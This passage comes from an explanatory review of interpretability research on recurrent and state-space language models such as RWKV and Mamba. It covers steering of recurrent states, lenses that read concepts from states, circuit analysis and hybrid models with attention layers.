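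It is also unclear how much of the small gain from combining the two edits depends on the state. Applying both is a stronger intervention than applying one, so a larger multiplier on the residual stream alone might have produced the same gain.

### Stories about dogs

Paulo and colleagues also used state steering to control free text. They asked RWKV-v5 7b for a story about dogs and added a state vector once, at the last token before the response. Each vector came from a single pair of instructions. The difference between "Use French" and "Write in English", multiplied by 0.5, made the model write the story in French. The difference between "Write about hate" and "Write about love" produced a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs with scorched fur.

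The appendix gives more examples, including one where the steering was too strong. A vector for text-message style produced a short post with hashtags at a multiplier of 1, but only "U ok?" at a multiplier of 2.

These stories show that one edit to the state can change the language, mood or style of a whole response. The team reports no success rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. The team also uses different multipliers for different stories and doesn't compare the edits with simply putting the instruction in the prompt.

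### What the state contains

Paulo and colleagues could steer the state without knowing what was in it, and suggested that future work try to extract predictions or knowledge from it. Wang and Reid did this in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) with a Jacobian lens, a method Gurnee and colleagues had introduced for transformers the same year.

The lens estimates how each number in the state affects the model's final layer. On 1,000 Wikipedia passages, Wang and Reid computed the derivative of the final layer's residual stream, at the current and later tokens, with respect to the state, then averaged the derivatives into a matrix J. If raising one entry of the state by 0.1 typically raises one final-layer coordinate by 0.2, the matching entry of J is 2. Multiplying a state by J converts it to the final layer's format, and the unembedding matrix then turns the result into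 a score for each token. Unlike the tuned lens, J requires no training to match the model's predictions.

Wang and Reid tested whether the lens could find concepts that a model needs on the way to an answer. To complete one prompt, the model must name what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and the lens should find "Seattle", which isn't in the prompt. The score depends on how highly the lens ranks the concept among all tokens at its best layer. It is 1 if the concept always comes first and 0 if it never reaches the top 100. The table gives the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba.

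| Task | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state did better than the residual stream on all six tasks. Scaling both readouts to the same length and combining them did better than either alone on five. Size alone does not explain the state's lead, because the multihop score fell to 0.021 when Wang and Reid shuffled the entries of the state before applying the lens. In the original Mamba and in Mamba-3, the state beat the residual stream on most tasks but not all.

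In the Space Needle prompt, the state lens at layer 28 ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processes the words about the northern border, then returns to first place at the final token. This pattern does not hold for every concept. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" becomes readable in the residual stream near the end and never enters the state lens's top 100, yet the model answers correctly.

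### Editing concepts in both places

Wang and Reid then used the lens to replace one concept with another. If x is an activation or a state, a the direction for the old concept and b the direction for the new one, both of length 1, the edited version is

x + |x·a|(b − a)

The product x·a measures how far x extends along the old direction, and taking its absolute value keeps the edit pointing from a towards b even when x·a is negative. They applied the edit at every token of the prompt, across roughly the middle half of the layers.

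In the simpler task, the model names something, such as a country. The edit replaces its likely answer, say Canada, with Brazil, and succeeds if Brazil is then among the five most probable next tokens. In the two-hop task, the model must use the new concept to reach a different answer. For example, when the edit replaces "elephant" with "snake" in a question about noses, the target answer is "tongue". The table gives the number of successes.

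| Model and task | Residual stream only | State only | Both | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B, naming | 417 | 290 | 426 | 446 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, naming | 291 | 258 | 333 | 335 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B, naming | 713 | 662 | 677 | 728 |
| Mamba 2.8B, two-hop | 5 | 1 | 4 | 90 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, two-hop | 12 | 2 | 6 | 90 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B, two-hop | 0 | 16 | 0 | 90 |

The naming results for the original Mamba resemble those of Paulo and colleagues in that editing the state works, and adding a state edit to a residual edit helps slightly. On Mamba-2, editing both succeeded in 333 of 335 trials, while random edits of the same size succeeded in at most four. On Mamba-3, however, editing both did worse than the residual edit alone.

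Interference is clearest in the two-hop task on Mamba-3. The state edit alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, one of which already met the criterion without any edit. Adding the residual edit reduced this to zero. With both edits, the model output the new concept itself in 74 of the 90 trials, such as "snake" where the answer should have been "tongue". An edit strong enough to make the model output a concept can evidently prevent it from reasoning with that concept.

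This interference depends on the form of the edit. With an earlier rule that used x·a without the absolute value, the joint edit succeeded in 14 trials and the state edit in 12. On Mamba-2 the residual edit did best, so the state is not generally the better place for two-hop edits. Wang and Reid did not match the sizes of the residual and state edits, so we cannot tell from their counts which place responds more to an edit of the same size.

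### Rescaling activations instead of adding to them

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, instead use steering to raise a model's benchmark scores. They multiply activations inside the recurrent block by a constant, without contrasting prompts or a steering vector. In Mamba 130m, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck, where they believe too much information passes through too few parameters. They switched off components of that layer one at a time to see which mattered for next-token prediction, then multiplied 435 of them by 5 and another 155 by 2. These are more than three quarters of the layer's 768 components, so the intervention is less selective than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

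Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. The conference abstract for *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* gives the same average for five models. The full paper does not resolve the discrepancy, because its description of the experiments refers to five models besides Mamba 130m but lists six, including two modified versions of Mamba.

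The paper also reports inconsistent results for steering Mamba on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It reports that steering improved the model by 17.5 per cent, its largest gain. But in a separate comparison of layers on the same benchmark, steering layer 20 gave an accuracy of 72.5 per cent, the same as the unsteered model, and steering any of the four nearby layers lowered it. That comparison supports layer 20 as the least harmful place to apply the rescaling, but it shows no improvement.

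## How the study was received and what it left untested

### Publication and later use

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose posted their preprint on 9 April 2024. It appeared on 11 April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI-25, a large general AI conference, in the track on AI alignment (volume 39, pages 27565–27572). They changed the title to *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* but kept the conclusion and the summary table of probe results. The main difference is that the conference version leaves out the appendices and refers readers to the preprint for them. Only the appendices give each probe's score on each task, so readers cannot spot the two errors in the summary table from the conference version alone.

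The study's code is public in EleutherAI's *rnn-engineering* repository (2024). By April 2025 the repository had two forks (copies that other users make to work on) and had last been updated in May 2024. The study appears to have no public reviews or direct replications. Six later papers that cite the study ran either different experiments or none.

Three of the six cite the study briefly as evidence that transformer methods carry over. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso write that all three methods transfer to Mamba, but leave out the weak steering results. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) mention the study in a single clause of *Who Asks, Who Answers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), is more qualified and lists the study among attempts to adapt transformer methods "with varying success".

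Wang and Reid built on the study most directly, by reading predictions from the recurrent state, as Paulo, Marshall and Belrose had suggested. Mohan and colleagues also cite the study but steer Mamba by a different method. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, present their result as a reason for caution in applying transformer methods to recurrent models.

### Circuits in Mamba

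Paulo and colleagues named the lack of circuit analysis as a limitation of their study. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, whereas a probe or a steering vector can work even if nobody knows this. Three months after the preprint, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso published what they describe as the first work to focus on circuits in Mamba.

They used a task called indirect object identification. In a prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren might go to the office, and then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", the name that has appeared only once. Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers, gets about 96 per cent of such prompts right.

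To find the layers that matter, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed one name so that the correct answer changed too. They ran the model on the altered prompt, then copied some of the resulting activations into a run on the original prompt. If d is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the score for each replacement is

(d after copying − d on the altered prompt) / (d on the original prompt − d on the altered prompt)

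If d is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the altered one and 1 after copying, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The copied activations have then moved the model halfway towards the other answer. Copying the inputs of layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

A further experiment separated layers that move information between tokens from layers that process each token in place. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first gave the token-mixing parts of every layer activations from the altered prompt. They then restored the layers one at a time, choosing whichever helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 always came first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, but layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of them, so layer 0's contribution usually doesn't depend on moving names between tokens.

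Inside layer 39, the short convolution shifts each name one position forward, so information about "Isaac" enters the recurrent state at the following token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then tested whether the layer represents names linearly. They averaged the input to the state-space model for each name. In new prompts, they subtracted the average for the original name and added the average for another. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the model then scored the new name above the original. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) also adds a difference between averages, so this result shows the same arithmetic working inside a recurrent block, at least for names.

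The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt but worked much less well for the two repeated names. Layer 39 therefore seems to receive a different representation when a name appears for the second time. Its convolution reaches only two tokens back in this model, too few to detect the repetition, so an earlier layer must do that. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how it does so, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into an answer. They also adapted automated search tools to Mamba and found a smaller set of connections with which the model still answered 88 per cent of held-out prompts correctly.

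Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba 130m with the transformer Pythia 160m in *Towards Universality*, which does not cite the study. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model's residual stream. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary (here 24,576 per layer). Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

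The best correlation between features in models of different architectures averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture lowered the average only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The closest matches are mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, while more complex features usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The result fits the study's finding that methods for the residual stream transfer, but the autoencoders did not take the recurrent state as input.

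*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more striking figure on weaker evidence, classifying 99.98 per cent of Mamba 130m's features as aligned with a feature in Pythia 70m. It defines the overlap between two features as the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Overlap above 0.35 counts as alignment, but the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the data, and the highest overlap for any feature was only 0.41. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would already overlap by 0.33. Without a random baseline, the 99.98 per cent figure is weak evidence that the models are similar.

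Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. In transformers, one attention head passes information about each token to the next token, and a second head uses it to find what followed A last time. In Mamba 130m, the convolution in layer 17 combines A and B and writes them into the state at the token after B. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from that state.

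The two algorithms are broadly similar, although Wang and colleagues did not measure the similarity. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-token delay in a larger Mamba model on a different task, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either experiment, though neither team knows why it occurs.

### A caution from Mamba-2

Researchers often look for the components that respond most strongly to something and conclude that these form the circuit for it. Jiang and Zhang tested this inference on Mamba's gate, which controls how strongly each token writes to the state. Each channel has its own gate in the original Mamba, while in Mamba-2 channels are grouped into heads that each share one gate. In both versions, the gate opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker.

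Jiang and Zhang use "probe" to mean a rule for selecting heads, not a trained classifier. The rule picks heads whose gate input is clearly higher at the opening marker than elsewhere, but not clearly higher at other kinds of boundary token. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, it selected about 254 heads, roughly 5 per cent of the total. They compared these with an equally large set of heads chosen for their high activation, and only 13 heads were in both sets.

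Jiang and Zhang switched off each set of heads and measured how much worse the model predicted the first eight tokens of a text. Switching off the probe's heads raised the loss by 1.70 nats more than switching off random heads did, and switching off the high-activation heads raised it by 2.40 nats more. (One extra nat of loss divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.) The probe had found heads that affect these predictions, but it had missed others that affect them at least as much.

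The two sets are less independent than their small overlap suggests. When Jiang and Zhang switched off only the 241 high-activation heads that the probe had not selected, the effect was no larger than for random heads. Most of that set's effect on the opening tokens therefore seems to depend on the 13 shared heads. The clearest evidence against a single circuit is that both sets still affected line-break prediction without the shared heads, by 6.58 nats for the probe's heads and 1.68 nats for the high-activation heads.

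Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the heads the probe identified work through the gate activity used to find them. In two sizes of Mamba-2, disturbing the gate's response to the input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A rise of 0.16 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 15 per cent, and a rise of 7.3 nats divides it by about 1,500. The heads are important, but very little of their effect depends on the gate activity that the probe measures.

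This mismatch did not appear in the original Mamba, the version that Paulo and colleagues used. Disturbing the gates of the selected channels in that model raised the loss on the opening tokens by up to 3.0 nats. However, one of the interventions was stronger in the original Mamba, where it removed the gate's whole value, than in Mamba-2, where it left a learned default in place. The real difference between the versions may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

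The result does not undermine the study's main findings. The CAA and state steering experiments changed the model's activations and measured how its answers changed, so they provide direct evidence of an effect. The tuned lens and the quirky-model probes show that the residual stream contains certain information, regardless of which components put it there. Jiang and Zhang's caution applies to readers who might also conclude that the model works out the answer in the layer where a probe scores best. Similarly, successful state steering doesn't show that the model normally stores the behaviour in the part of the state that was edited.

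### Models that mix recurrence with attention

Paulo and colleagues left out the hybrid StripedHyena because of its attention layers. Hybrids like it have since become common among open models. Zeng and colleagues name Nemotron-H (2025), Kimi Linear (2025), IBM's Granite 4.0 (October 2025) and Qwen3.5 (February 2026). Purely recurrent models are poor at retrieving exact details from earlier text, and adding even a small share of attention layers greatly reduces this weakness.

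Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent layers do more than summarise the prompt and leave the retrieving to the attention layers. Their prompts contain a small dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of the keys. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers, with one attention layer after every three recurrent ones. When they cut the model off after successive layers, retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer.

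They then took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. At the final token, they copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 from the first prompt into the second. In 97 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt format, the model answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's. Copying any other block of three recurrent layers had no effect in the main format, and neither did copying a single layer.

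An attention layer retrieves information by comparing a query, computed at the current token, with the keys of earlier tokens. To see which the recurrent block affects, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. Layer 19 favoured the right entry on only about half of the prompts when the query lacked the block's contribution, but on all of them when the keys lacked it. The recurrent block therefore helps specify what the attention layer looks up.

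Zeng and colleagues redirected the answer in 99 per cent of cases by copying the block's complete recurrent state from a matching prompt just before the final token. This effect is much stronger than the one Paulo and colleagues obtained by steering the state, but the two are only roughly comparable, because steering adds an average difference that has to work across many questions.

Removing the block, unlike replacing its output, left the model able to answer every question correctly in the main format. Layer 19 almost stopped attending to the right entry, but later attention layers made up for the loss. In a purely recurrent model, information about earlier tokens can reach later ones only through the layers' states. A hybrid's attention layers can access earlier tokens directly, so deleting something from one recurrent state may not remove it from the model.

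The mechanism also carries over between model families to some extent. When Zeng and colleagues removed the corresponding blocks from a 7-billion-parameter Granite model, which uses Mamba-2 layers, its accuracy fell to zero. Inserting the Qwen block in their place, with fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations, raised it to 94 per cent. The reverse exchange worked poorly, raising accuracy from 35 per cent with the block removed to 46 per cent.

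In larger models, this function is spread over several blocks. Copying any single block did not redirect the answer in Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but copying several together did so in 98 and 75 per cent of cases respectively. The 35B model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Barez and colleagues warn that changing an activation in such a model can also change which subnetworks later layers use, which makes the effect of the change harder to interpret.

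Zeng and colleagues did not try CAA, the tuned lens or the quirky-model probes. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested no hybrid models, which mix recurrence with attention. Hybrids also have a residual stream, so there is good reason to expect these methods to work on them.

### Open questions about the recurrent state

Barez and colleagues list three questions about recurrent models in general that work on transformers has not addressed. The first is how a model stores and updates information in its state. Wang and Reid's lens gives a partial answer by showing which concepts can be read from the state. The second is how to trace causes across state updates, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did for names in one layer on one task. The third is whether the state represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for studying superposition,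 but Wang and colleagues and Nagaraj and colleagues both trained theirs on the residual stream rather than the state.
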